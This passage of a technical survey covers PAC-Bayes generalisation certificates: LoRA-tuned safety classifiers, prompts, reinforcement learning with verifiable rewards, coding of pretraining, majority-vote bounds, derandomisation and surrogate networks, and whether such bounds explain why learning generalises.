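Including the length announcements, the two descriptions have 592 and 91 bits, so their KL divergences are at most 410 and 63 nats. With 10,000 examples, a training error of 0.15 and δ = 0.05, kl inversion gives a certificate of 0.271 for the longer description and 0.196 for the shorter one. A description with no bits would give 0.165, so the 80-bit adaptor's certificate is already fairly close to the best possible at that training error.

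### How many bits are worth keeping

Rounding more coarsely shortens the description but makes the judge less accurate. The best λ in Catoni's bound determines how much the training error must fall to offset each extra bit. For an 80-bit description and a training error of 0.15, this is 0.0008 with 792 examples and 0.00004 with 300,000. Storing the 32 numbers in 4 bits each instead of 2 adds 64 bits, which tightens the bound if it lowers the training error by more than 0.05 with 792 examples, or by more than 0.002 with 300,000.

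In the experiments, 2-bit rounding raised the training loss by 0.065 on average and 4-bit rounding by 0.004. The average certificate was better with 2 bits on the two small benchmarks and with 4 bits on the two large ones, as expected from the exchange rate.

### Certificates for safety judges

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned five existing safety models, two from the Llama Guard 3 family and three from Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They certified the error rate and the Brier score on four benchmarks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). All certificates have δ = 0.05 and use the same examples for training and evaluation. The table gives the range over the five models.

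| Benchmark | Examples | Test error, LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certificate for the error, LoRA-GT | Certificate for the Brier score, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.09–0.11 | 0.14–0.20 | 0.36–0.40 | 0.31–0.34 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.13–0.20 | 0.26–0.31 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 0.11–0.12 | 0.14–0.28 | 0.18–0.32 | 0.14–0.22 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.17–0.23 | 0.13–0.16 |

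LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss, while ordinary LoRA's certificate was always vacuous. Even the shortest LoRA description, at 0.8 million bits, amounts to 1.8 nats per BeaverTails example. The adaptor's description length predicted the certificate's tightness better than the base model's size did.

The loss of accuracy is slight on BeaverTails, as Lamb and colleagues say it generally is, but on Egida three of the five models made nearly twice as many errors with LoRA-GT as with LoRA, and on Aegis the smaller Llama Guard model's error rate rose from 0.118 to 0.282. Most of this loss was present before rounding, so it comes from training so few parameters. As with Gaussian posteriors, the predictor with the best certificate is not the most accurate one.

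The paper presents training on all the data as an advantage over holding out a test set, but in its own comparison the PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter than test-set bounds only when the test set was very small, by up to 0.27 on Egida. Holding out about 10% of the data was enough to make the test-set bounds tighter on Egida and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% was enough on Aegis. For example, a judge that makes 12 mistakes on 79 held-out Egida examples has a Chernoff bound of 0.27, while the lowest certificate from all 792 examples is 0.36.

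Each certificate also covers responses from only one source. The BeaverTails responses all come from Alpaca-7B, so a guarantee for judging them does not carry over to another model's responses. If the adaptor stays fixed, a new certificate requires new labelled examples and one pass over them.

### What the pretrained model may have seen

The 80 bits describe only the adaptation, not the base model's billions of weights. The certificate still limits the error rate of the whole judge, but it does not explain how the base model came to recognise unsafe text. It is valid only if the base model did not learn from the examples used to compute the certificate.

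If a base model had memorised all 792 Egida examples during pretraining, its decoder would contain the lookup table described earlier. The model would need no adaptation and make no training errors, so its certificate would be below 0.01 whatever its error rate on new examples. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the base models' training data, but they can't be sure, because the makers of such models rarely publish everything they trained on. Using examples collected after the base model was finished would rule out such memorisation.

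### Prompts as hypotheses

A prompt describes a change in a model's behaviour even more briefly, since it leaves the weights unchanged. In 2023 Victor Akinwande and others treated the prompt as the hypothesis and used a language model as the prior, so that P(h) is the probability the model assigns to the prompt's text. With thousands of labelled images, their bounds for image classifiers that take text prompts were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

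Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried the same idea with a few hundred examples. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments contain hate speech. An automatic search edited the prompt over 200 steps to minimise the bound, at a failure probability of 0.1.

The prior improved when the language model read a sentence about the task before assigning probabilities to prompts. The sentence explains that the aim is to find classification labels for hate speech detection. With this prior, the search selected "Is this hate speech?", which has a divergence of 17.4 nats (25 bits). This prompt misclassified 13.1% of 160 training examples and 11.2% of the test examples, and its certificate was 0.468. Without the sentence, the search selected a different prompt with a divergence of 44.5 nats, whose certificate at the same sample size would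 be 0.734. When the search optimised only accuracy, it found a long prompt with a training error of 8.7%, a test error of 14.1% and a vacuous bound. The differences in test error are within the statistical noise.

Madras and colleagues state a bound whose last term is 2K, which would give 0.61 for the best prompt. Their figure of 0.468 follows from the tighter formula L̂(Q) + K + √(2L̂(Q)K), which is also valid, and kl inversion would lower it to 0.37. They also tried a prior fitted by automatic search to successful prompts from an earlier run. Its bound of 0.695 holds only if the earlier run used different examples from those used to compute the bound.

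With so few examples, a handwritten prompt is a strong alternative to searching for one. A person can write "Does this input contain hate speech?" without looking at any data, and the bound for a prompt fixed in advance has no divergence term. This prompt's training error was 17.5%. If it had that error on 160 examples, the Chernoff bound would be 0.25, far below the 0.468 for the prompt that the search found.

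### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as calculations or code with tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, give a guaranteed lower limit on the share of new problems solved by a model trained for such tasks.

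The difficulty is that a language model picks its tokens at random, so it can answer the same problem correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Zhu and colleagues move this randomness out of the model. They add independent noise from the Gumbel distribution to the score of each possible token and pick the token with the highest total, which gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the problem, the noise and the model, and the noise does not depend on the model. Hoeffding's inequality and the weighted union bound can therefore be applied twice, once to the draw of the problems and once to the draw of the noise.

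If ℓ is the code length in bits, n the number of training problems and r the number of answers sampled per problem, the main penalty is

(1 + 1/√r) √( (ℓ ln 2 + 2 ln ℓ + ln(3/δ)) / (2n) ).

A further 0.022 comes from measuring the accuracy on only 4,096 of the problems, with 64 answers each.

The method trains two models from the same base model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters. A teacher with a large LoRA adaptor is trained by reinforcement learning. A student with a TinyLoRA adaptor then learns to imitate it, using the teacher's token probabilities as feedback on the student's own answers. The student has 3,984 trainable numbers, and the method rounds each to one of five values. The code records which value each number takes, the five values themselves (80 bits) and how many values there are (4 bits). Using a teacher does not loosen the bound, which holds however the learner found the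 student. Without the teacher, the lower limits on accuracy were 15% worse on average.

The table gives the sample sizes and code lengths. The last column is the total penalty from the formula at δ = 0.05.

| Task | Training problems | Code length in bits | Certified accuracy below measured accuracy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 points |
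| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.4 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 points |

The lower limits were 9 to 51 points above the measured accuracy of the base model, so they certify an improvement. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy, and their descriptions were on average about 15,000 times shorter.

The base model must be independent of the sample. Some of the general-knowledge questions come from collections that had been public for years when Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, and if its pretraining included them, this condition fails. The 2.5 million database questions concern 16,583 databases, so the certificate covers only further questions about those same databases. For a guarantee about new databases, the sample size would be 16,583, and the main penalty would rise from 0.04 to more than 0.4.

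### Coding a model through its training

Fine-tuning bounds leave out everything the base model learned. A bound for pretraining itself must count the bits needed to describe a model trained from random weights. Marc Finzi and others obtained such a bound in 2025 by rounding every weight to 4 bits. Developers commonly train with about 20 tokens per parameter because that ratio makes good use of a given amount of computing. At that ratio, describing the 4-bit weights takes 0.14 nats per training token, whatever the model's size.

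Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process instead of the weights. Training alternates between a student, which is the model to be certified, and a teacher that learns from real text. At each step:

1. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
2. The encoder selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected batch a random sample from the teacher's distribution.
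3. The code records only the position of that candidate in the list.
4. The student trains on the selected batch.

The decoder starts from the same random weights, generates the same candidates, looks up the recorded positions and repeats the same training steps, so it ends with the same student without needing the teacher or the real text. The message for each step takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions over a batch. If the two distributions agree, the first candidate will do and the message is very short. The total length therefore depends on how much the two distributions differ during training, and not directly on the number of parameters or the randomness of the text.

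At 20 training tokens per parameter, the code length was about 1 bit per parameter. The bound that Qiu and colleagues use adds C ln V + √(2C) to the training loss, plus a third term that depends on how much the loss varies. Here C is the code length in nats per training token and V is the number of possible tokens. With GPT-2's 50,257 possible tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, the bound adds at least 2.0 nats for a code of 4 bits per parameter and at least 0.64 nats for 1 bit per parameter.

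Some of their figures are for web text split into single characters, with 96 possible symbols. With 2 billion characters of training text, the bound on the loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters. Uniform guessing has a loss of 4.56 nats. At 20 characters per parameter, the total penalty for the largest of these models was 0.26 nats, so by the formula its code had at most about half a bit per parameter, or 15 megabytes. On ordinary web text, with models of up to a billion parameters, the bounds were also tighter than those for a hypothetical 4-bit rounding that loses no accuracy, and they tightened as the models grew.

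Nobody has written out these codes. Finding a suitable candidate means searching through about 2^D of them, where D is the divergence in bits, so encoding a batch with a divergence of 1,000 bits is infeasible. Qiu and colleagues instead draw the batch from the teacher and add up the estimated divergences. A bound requires only that a short code exists, and they prove that the code's actual length would be close to this sum. For a model with 100 million parameters, they estimate that the difference is less than 1% with 99% probability.

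The theorem, which Finzi and others proved, also has a narrow scope: it bounds the expected loss when each token is redrawn after the same preceding text, not the loss on new documents. As with the martingale bounds for sequential data, the contexts are those of the training text, so memorising a passage that has only one possible continuation creates no gap between the training loss and the loss the theorem bounds. A bound for new text would have to treat whole sequences as examples. With sequences of 512 tokens, 20 tokens per parameter and 1 bit per parameter, the code would take about 18 nats per example, which is too much for a useful bound of this form.

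## From a random predictor to a fixed one

Most of the certificates so far bound L(Q), the average loss of a predictor that draws a fresh hypothesis for every input. The exceptions are those for compressed models, whose posterior is a point mass. People rarely deploy a random predictor, which can give the same picture different labels on different draws. They average the outputs of many hypotheses, let the hypotheses vote, keep a single draw, or use the network at the centre of the posterior. A bound on L(Q) carries over to some of these unchanged, to others only with a penalty, and to the central network only under further assumptions.

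### Averaging the predictions

Averaging costs nothing if the loss is convex in the prediction. A function is convex if its value at the average of two points never exceeds the average of its values at those points, and Jensen's inequality extends this to averages over any distribution. Let f_Q(x) be the average of h(x) over hypotheses drawn from Q. On every example, the loss of f_Q is at most the average loss of the draws, so

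L(f_Q) ≤ L(Q).

Any upper bound on L(Q) is therefore also an upper bound on L(f_Q), with the same δ. For squared error, L(f_Q) is lower than L(Q) by exactly the variance of the predictions. Suppose the right answer is 0.5 and Q puts half its weight on a hypothesis that predicts 0.2 and half on one that predicts 0.6. The average loss is 0.05, but the average prediction, 0.4, has a loss of 0.01.

The cross-entropy is convex in the probability of the correct label, but the clipped version used to certify networks is not, because it is flat below the clipping point and falls steeply just above it. The inequality still holds if the predictor clips each network's probabilities before averaging them.

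For linear predictors, averaging the weights gives the same result as averaging the outputs, but for neural networks it can fail completely. For example, the predictor abx computes x when a and b are both 1, and also when both are −1. Averaging these two settings gives a = b = 0, so the predictor outputs zero for every input.

### The majority vote and the factor of two

The error count is not convex, so classification needs another argument. The usual fixed predictor is the majority vote, which outputs the label with the most weight under Q. For a given example, let W be the share of Q's weight on hypotheses that get it wrong. The average of W over examples is L(Q).

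If the vote errs, some wrong label has at least as much weight as the correct one. The correct label then has at most half the weight, so W is at least ½. The vote's loss on each example, 0 or 1, is therefore at most 2W, and averaging over examples gives

L(vote) ≤ 2L(Q).

The factor of two in Langford and Shawe-Taylor's margin bound arises because a majority vote's error rate is at most twice the average error rate of the classifiers voting. This inequality applies to a linear classifier w because w makes the same predictions as the majority vote of classifiers drawn from a Gaussian centred on it. It does not cover a neural network in the same way, because the network's predictions generally differ from the majority vote of networks drawn from a Gaussian centred on its weights.

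The factor of two can be almost exact. Suppose 101 voters have equal weight, 51 of them are wrong on the same 20% of inputs and right on the rest, and the other 50 are always right. A random voter errs on 51 × 0.2/101 of inputs, or 10.1%, on average. The majority vote errs on 20%, because the wrong voters outnumber the others on those inputs.

Voting helps when the voters' errors don't coincide. If three voters err independently, each on 30% of inputs, their majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are, which has probability 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216. The factor-of-two limit on the vote's error is 0.6. With 101 such voters, the vote's error is about 0.00001, but the limit is still 0.6 because L(Q) is the same.

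### Bounds that use agreement between voters

A better limit has to use how often the voters err together. Masegosa, Lorenzen and colleagues (2020), in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote*, start from the fact that if W is at least ½, then 4W² is at least 1. The average of W² is the probability that two hypotheses, drawn independently from Q, both err on the same example. They call this the tandem loss, written T here, and obtain

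L(vote) ≤ 4T.

With two labels, T equals L(Q) − D/2, where D is the probability that two independent draws disagree, so the second-order bound is smaller than 2L(Q) exactly when D is larger than L(Q).

The older C-bound, from work by Alexandre Lacasse and others in 2006, uses the same two quantities more efficiently. The variance of W is V = T − L(Q)². The vote can err only if W exceeds its mean L(Q) by at least ½ − L(Q), and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits the probability of that. If L(Q) is below ½,

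L(vote) ≤ V / ( V + (½ − L(Q))² ).

The table compares the three limits for voters of equal weight.

| Voters | Vote's error | 2L(Q) | 4T | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 voters, 51 wrong on the same 20% of inputs | 0.200 | 0.202 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 3 independent voters with error 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.636 |
| 101 independent voters with error 0.3 | 0.00001 | 0.600 | 0.368 | 0.049 |
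| 10 voters, each wrong on a different tenth of inputs | 0 | 0.200 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 10 identical voters with error 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.360 |

The C-bound is never looser than 4T. In *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015), Germain, Lacasse and colleagues prove that whenever the C-bound is below 2L(Q), some pattern of votes with the same L(Q) and D attains it, so no bound based on those two numbers alone could be smaller. They also ran AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote step by step, on several datasets. On test data, the C-bound was almost linearly related to the vote's error, while L(Q), D and the variance each showed no clear relation to that error.

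The C-bound can become much looser when T has to be estimated from data. For the 101 independent voters, T is 0.092. If we can only establish from the sample that T is at most 0.11, the C-bound rises from 0.05 to 0.33, even if we know L(Q) exactly, while 4T rises only from 0.37 to 0.44.

PAC-Bayes bounds apply to T directly if we treat a pair of hypotheses as one hypothesis that errs when both members err. Drawing both members independently doubles the divergence. With T̂ for the tandem loss on the sample, the γ bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q and every γ between 0 and 2,

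L(vote) ≤ 4 [ T̂/(1 − γ/2) + ( 2KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / ( nγ(1 − γ/2) ) ].

With two labels, one can also estimate D from unlabelled examples. Masegosa and colleagues expect this to help only when there are more than about n² of them, because D is large in the cases of interest and a large average is harder to estimate precisely.

### Learning the weights of a vote

Masegosa and colleagues tested the bounds on random forests, which are votes of decision trees that each train on a random resample of the data. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples, which are used to evaluate the tree. The prior is over the 100 positions in the forest, so it does not depend on the data. A pair of trees must be evaluated on examples that both resamples left out, only about 14%, which puts the tandem loss at a disadvantage.

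The experiments used 16 datasets with 3,000 to 70,000 examples. With equal weights on all trees, the factor-of-two bound was the tightest on most datasets and the second-order bound on five. But the second-order bound was the better one to minimise when choosing the weights. Minimising the factor-of-two bound put nearly all the weight on a few of the best trees, and the vote's test error rose considerably on every dataset. Minimising the second-order bound spread the weight over many trees and typically left the test error unchanged or slightly lower. This happens because L(Q) does not account for disagreement between trees, so minimising it gives little weight to a tree that is slightly worse but errs on different inputs.

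The best-known algorithm based on the C-bound is MinCq, which Germain and colleagues describe in the 2015 paper. It minimises the C-bound on the training data, and a reformulation turns this into a quadratic program with a single minimum. In their experiments MinCq was competitive with AdaBoost and the support vector machine.

MinCq's guarantee has no KL term. For every voter h, the set of voters also contains a mirror image that always gives the opposite label. The posterior Q may move weight between h and its mirror image, but the pair must keep the total weight that the prior P gave it. If a voter has training loss a and population loss b, its mirror image has losses 1 − a and 1 − b, and the binary kl between training and population loss is the same for both. The average kl under Q therefore equals the average under P, so the bound needs no penalty for moving from P to Q. Masegosa and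 colleagues object that the learner can't take weight away from a pair whose members are both poor. The construction also works only with two labels.

MinCq does not scale to large datasets. A later algorithm, CB-Boost, adds voters one at a time, which is faster and produces majority votes with fewer voters. Both minimise the C-bound computed on the sample, without a penalty for sampling error, so the guarantees for the resulting votes can be vacuous. Paul Viallard and others point this out in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) and propose algorithms that minimise PAC-Bayes bounds on the true C-bound.

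### One hypothesis drawn once

Someone who wants a single network can draw it from Q once and keep it, but the averaged bound does not cover a single draw. A separate bound does. Suppose a rule turns each sample into a posterior Q, and h is a single draw from Q. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw together,

kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ≤ ( ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n.

For hypotheses drawn from P, the average of exp(n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h))) over samples and hypotheses is at most 2√n. Multiplying each term by P(h)/Q(h) turns this into an average under Q. Applying Markov's inequality to the joint draw of sample and hypothesis then gives the bound. The proof does not need the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

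The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over Q, and the single-draw bound replaces this average with the value for the hypothesis drawn. For two Gaussians of equal width, this value varies around the divergence with standard deviation √(2KL(Q‖P)), which is about 24 nats when the divergence is 300 nats. In the earlier example with 30,000 training examples and a training loss of 0.02, a draw whose value is two standard deviations above the average has a limit of 0.050 instead of 0.047, if its training loss is the same.

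The single-draw bound is weaker than the averaged bound because it holds only for one posterior, chosen before drawing, rather than for every Q at once. Redrawing until the certificate looks good invalidates it, but we can decide in advance to make ten draws, allow each a failure probability of δ/10, and keep the best. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* credits Viallard and others with a general framework for bounds of this kind, called disintegrated bounds.

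### The network at the centre

The drawn network still contains the noise that made the divergence finite. Most users would rather have the network at the centre of the posterior, w̄, which usually has a lower error. An older way to bound its error uses margins, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest other score. In a 2018 argument by Behnam Neyshabur and others, the noise is small enough to change every score by less than a quarter of some margin γ, so the margin changes by less than γ/2. If w̄ errs on an example, every noisy network therefore has a margin below γ/2 on that example. If a noisy network has a margin below γ/2 on a training example, w̄ has a margin below γ on it. Combining these facts with a PAC-Bayes bound for the noisy networks limits the error of w̄ to the share of training examples on which its margin is at most γ, plus a penalty. But noise that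 small makes the divergence large, and gradient descent cannot directly minimise a count of small margins.

The smoothness method, which Alexandre Lemire Paquin and others published in June 2026, avoids margins. It starts from an identity. Let J be the loss of w̄ on an example minus the average loss of the noisy networks on it. Then

L(w̄) = L̂(w̄) + [ L(Q) − L̂(Q) ] + [ average of J over the source − average of J over the sample ].

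A PAC-Bayes bound limits the middle bracket. The last bracket is exactly the term added by replacing the randomised predictor with w̄, and it is small if J cannot fit chance features of the sample. Lemire Paquin and others limit it simultaneously for all w̄ of length at most R, assuming the loss has a bounded slope that changes at a rate of at most β. For neural networks, the outputs must also be twice differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU units.

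For a linear classifier with k labels, inputs of length at most M, a loss between 0 and 1, and prior and posterior of width σ, with the prior centred on zero, the result is

L(w̄) ≤ L̂(w̄) + 2√2·βRσkM²/√n + 4βkM²σ²√(2 ln(8/δ)/n) + √( (‖w̄‖²/(2σ²) + ln(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ).

More noise shrinks the last term and increases the two before it. With 60,000 examples, ten labels, M = 1, β = 0.1, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.4, and R and ‖w̄‖ both equal to 10, the three added terms are 0.046, 0.008 and 0.052. All three vanish as n grows. This is an advantage even when the loss is convex in the weights. Jensen's inequality then bounds L(w̄) through L̂(Q), but the difference between L̂(Q) and L̂(w̄) need not shrink with more data. The error count is not smooth, so a bound on errors needs a smooth loss that is never below the error count.

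For networks, the method does not yet give certificates. On MNIST, with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function, the bound equals 1 at the true sample size. To compare it with a margin bound by Biggs and Guedj, Lemire Paquin and others used hypothetical sample sizes of 6 billion and 100 billion, and replaced worst cases over all weights with the largest values seen in training. As the layer widened, the test error stayed about the same, but both bounds grew. At the lower of two learning rates, doubling the width raised the smoothness bound by about 21% and the margin bound by about 69%. The theory also led to a penalty on how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. Adding it to ordinary large-batch training of an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 raised test accuracy from 78.8% to between 81.2% and 81.7%.

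### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Another approach leaves the network exactly as it is. Whenever a network f errs, either a second network h errs too or the two disagree. So for any h,

L(f) ≤ L(h) + (probability that f and h disagree).

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, take h to be a surrogate that already has a good certificate. They estimate the disagreement on m examples that neither network trained on, which requires no labels, and use the binomial bound to turn the observed rate into a limit on the true one. If the surrogate is a randomised predictor, they average the disagreement over draws from Q and use kl inversion. They assume nothing about the architecture or training of f, only that all the examples come independently from the same source.

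They certified a convolutional network on MNIST, using about 10,800 examples to measure disagreement, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, using about 9,000. All certificates hold with probability 0.99. Two older kinds of bound also apply to unmodified networks. One was vacuous on both datasets, and the other gave bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with three kinds of surrogate.

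| Surrogate | MNIST certificate (test error of f: 0.50%) | CIFAR-10 certificate (test error of f: 5.84%) |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes randomised network | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

The tightest certificates come from the random subset and do not use PAC-Bayes. The labelled examples outside the subset serve as an ordinary test set for the surrogate. The PAC-Bayes surrogates stayed very close to their learned priors, with divergences of 4.7 nats on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10, so here too the posterior adds little to what is essentially a held-out evaluation.

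On CIFAR-10, the PAC-Bayes surrogate h had a certificate of 14.0%, and its disagreement with f added about as much again. The rate at which two networks disagree is at least the difference between their error rates, so the sum can never be less than 2L(h) − L(f), however much data there is. The surrogate's test error was 11.3%, which puts this floor at about 17%, nearly three times the error of f. A more accurate surrogate would lower the floor, but an accurate surrogate with a tight certificate is hard to find.

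The method compares even less favourably with a labelled test set. If we used the labels of the examples set aside to measure disagreement, and f had an error rate of 0.50% on those from MNIST and 5.84% on those from CIFAR-10, the binomial bounds would be about 0.7% and 6.5%. The method is therefore useful mainly when labels are expensive and unlabelled examples are cheap.

One can also train the surrogate to imitate f on the unlabelled examples. The disagreement bound must then hold for all surrogates at once, so the surrogate's description length counts twice. Bazinet and colleagues did this for two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They used a smooth loss that cannot exceed 0.18. The certificate was 0.059 for DistilBERT, whose test loss was 0.012, and 0.152 for GPT-2, whose test loss was 0.010.

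The disagreement term is also useful alone, for checking whether a compressed copy of a model will perform as well as the original. Both language models are too large for a useful certificate, even with their weights rounded to 4 bits. But with suitable rounding methods, the 4-bit copies disagreed with the originals so rarely that the error rates of copy and original can differ by at most about two percentage points.

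## Whether the bounds explain why learning generalises

A certificate of 0.03 limits the average error of one trained predictor on new data, and it is just as useful if nobody knows why the predictor works. An explanation must identify something about the network, the data or the training that accounts for the low error and is missing when the error is high. A held-out test set gives a certificate but no explanation. PAC-Bayes bounds might give both, because they contain KL(Q‖P), which could be part of the reason for the low error.

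### Wide regions of good weights

Dziugaite and Roy computed their 2017 bounds to try to explain why neural networks generalise. Chiyuan Zhang and others had recently shown that gradient descent can fit random labels almost as easily as real ones, so the size of the network can't be what prevents overfitting on real labels. Bounds that depend only on size need at least as many examples as weights, and on MNIST a first layer of 72 hidden units already has too many weights.

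Dziugaite and Roy start from the hypothesis that gradient descent finds good weights only if a large volume of nearly equally good weights surrounds them. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber called such regions flat minima in the 1990s and argued that weights in a flat region need fewer digits to write down. In a PAC-Bayes bound, flatness lowers the divergence. In the earlier example, a weight with curvature 0.01 settles at half the prior's width, which adds 0.32 nats to the divergence. With a hundredth of that curvature, it would add 0.0002 nats. Over a million weights, the totals are about 320,000 and 200 nats.

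Their results fit the hypothesis. The bounds were informative for all six networks trained on real labels and vacuous for the one trained on random labels, and they grew little with the number of weights. On real labels, optimising the bound left the original network closer to the centre of the posterior than 99% of the networks drawn from that posterior, while on random labels the centre moved far from the original network. The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because with half a million weights nearly every draw is about 700 standard deviations from the centre.

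*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still describes the link between flat minima and small KL terms as a theoretical explanation of what practitioners observe. Its bounds fit the shape of the noise to the network, with more noise in directions that barely affect the network's outputs.

However, flatness alone can't explain generalisation. Laurent Dinh and others pointed out in 2017 that multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the curvature in the outgoing weights rises a hundredfold, so a flat minimum becomes a sharp one. The KL divergence depends on the width of the posterior relative to the prior, so the prior determines which of these equivalent networks counts as flat.

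### Certificates as a ranking of models

If the bound captures why some networks do better than others, it should at least rank them correctly. In 600 runs by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, those with lower certificates tended to have lower test errors. The trend was weaker for the network at the posterior's centre, which the certificate doesn't cover.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because those runs used learned priors. With a learned prior the divergence is usually close to zero, so the certificate is little more than an error rate on examples that the prior never used, which would predict test error under any theory. When the divergence contributes more, ranking by certificate can fail. With data-free priors, Bayes by backprop had the loosest certificate and the lowest test error of the four objectives, for both the convolutional network (0.365 and 0.015) and the fully connected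 one.

In 2020, Yiding Jiang and others made a broader comparison of more than 40 measures across thousands of convolutional networks. Measures based on sharpness and PAC-Bayes were among the best on average at predicting the gap between training and test error. Dziugaite and others replied the same year that averages hide failures. For every measure they examined, some changes to the training settings moved the gap in the opposite direction to the prediction.

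### The predictor that the bound describes

Dziugaite and Roy's bound applies to a randomised network obtained by further optimisation, which has nearly twice the test error of the original network whose success needed explaining. The bound shows that good weights surround the original solution, but it gives no guarantee for that solution and doesn't show that gradient descent tends to end in such places. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether it does, and suspect that this requires labels nearly free of noise. They say that they can demonstrate nontrivial generalisation but can't entirely explain its magnitude.

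### An easy task with no useful bound

Roi Livni and Shay Moran showed in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020) that a learner can do well even when its divergence from every prior is very large. In their task, each input is a number, and each hypothesis answers 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. If some threshold labels everything correctly, learning is easy, because the learner can choose any threshold between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. With 1,000 examples, the chosen threshold's error is at most 0.0037 with probability 0.95, whatever distribution the examples come from.

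The theorem holds for any algorithm that learns this task, any sample size and any number B, however large. If the inputs can range over enough whole numbers, there is a source that some threshold labels perfectly and for which the divergence exceeds B on at least a constant fraction of samples, whatever the prior. The source does not depend on the prior, so even someone who knew the source exactly, but not the sample, could not choose a good prior.

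For example, suppose a simple learner draws its threshold uniformly from the gap between the two nearest examples with different labels. This works well if the n inputs are evenly spaced. The gap then covers about 2/n of the range, so with 1,000 examples the divergence from a uniform prior is only about 6 nats.

Now suppose the source draws powers of ten, 10^k, with k uniform between 1 and 10^1000. If the smallest example labelled 1 is 10^b, at least nine tenths of the gap lies between 10^(b−1) and 10^b, so the posterior nearly determines b. But b depends on which examples happen to be drawn and has roughly 10^997 plausible values, so no prior can favour the right one in advance. The divergence is therefore about 2,300 nats. With 1,000 examples the kl bound is 0.90, although the true error is about 0.001.

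A learner that drew its threshold uniformly on a logarithmic scale would cope with this source, but not with a more uneven one. Livni and Moran prove that there is such a source for every learner. They use Ramsey theory, which finds regular patterns inside any large enough structure, to select inputs on which the algorithm's average prediction for a new point depends almost entirely on how many examples lie below that point. A successful learner has to move from answering mostly 0 to answering mostly 1, so its average prediction must jump at one of the examples. The posterior then reveals where that example is, and the more possible positions there are, the larger the divergence.

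The theorem has little bearing on practical certificates, because it applies only when the number of possible inputs is astronomically large. If inputs are 64-bit numbers, a uniform prior over all the thresholds gives a divergence of at most about 44 nats, and 1,000 examples give a bound of about 0.05. The theorem also doesn't apply to priors built from half of the sample. It matters more for explanation, because a small divergence is enough for good performance on new data but isn't necessary, so it can't be the general reason why learning works.

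### What a small bound requires of the prior

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?*, ask what the prior must be like for some posterior to have a small bound. They study bounds that depend on the data only through L̂(Q) and increase with both L̂(Q) and a divergence from the prior. These include the simplest, classic and kl bounds, but not bounds that use an estimate of the variance. They prove that the smallest value such a bound can reach depends only on how the training loss is distributed under the prior.

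The minimum of the simplest bound depends on the hypotheses only through their training losses and prior weights, because they enter its formula only through Z = E_P[e^(−λL̂)]. More generally, redistributing any posterior's weight among hypotheses with the same training loss, in proportion to the prior, leaves L̂(Q) unchanged and cannot increase the divergence. Given the prior, the best posterior can therefore be described by a distribution over a single number, the training loss, however many weights the network has.

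The bound depends much less on the average loss under the prior than on how much probability the prior gives to good hypotheses. In one case from the paper, with 500 examples, a prior that splits its weight between a hypothesis with no errors and one with error 0.5 gives a bound of 0.062. A prior concentrated on one hypothesis with error 0.1 gives a higher bound, 0.155, although its average loss is lower.

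If the training loss of networks drawn from the prior had the same distribution on real labels as on random ones, the best bound would be the same for both. On random two-class labels, a valid bound can't be below 0.5, except on the few samples where it fails. A small bound on real labels therefore means the prior already favoured networks that fit real labels.

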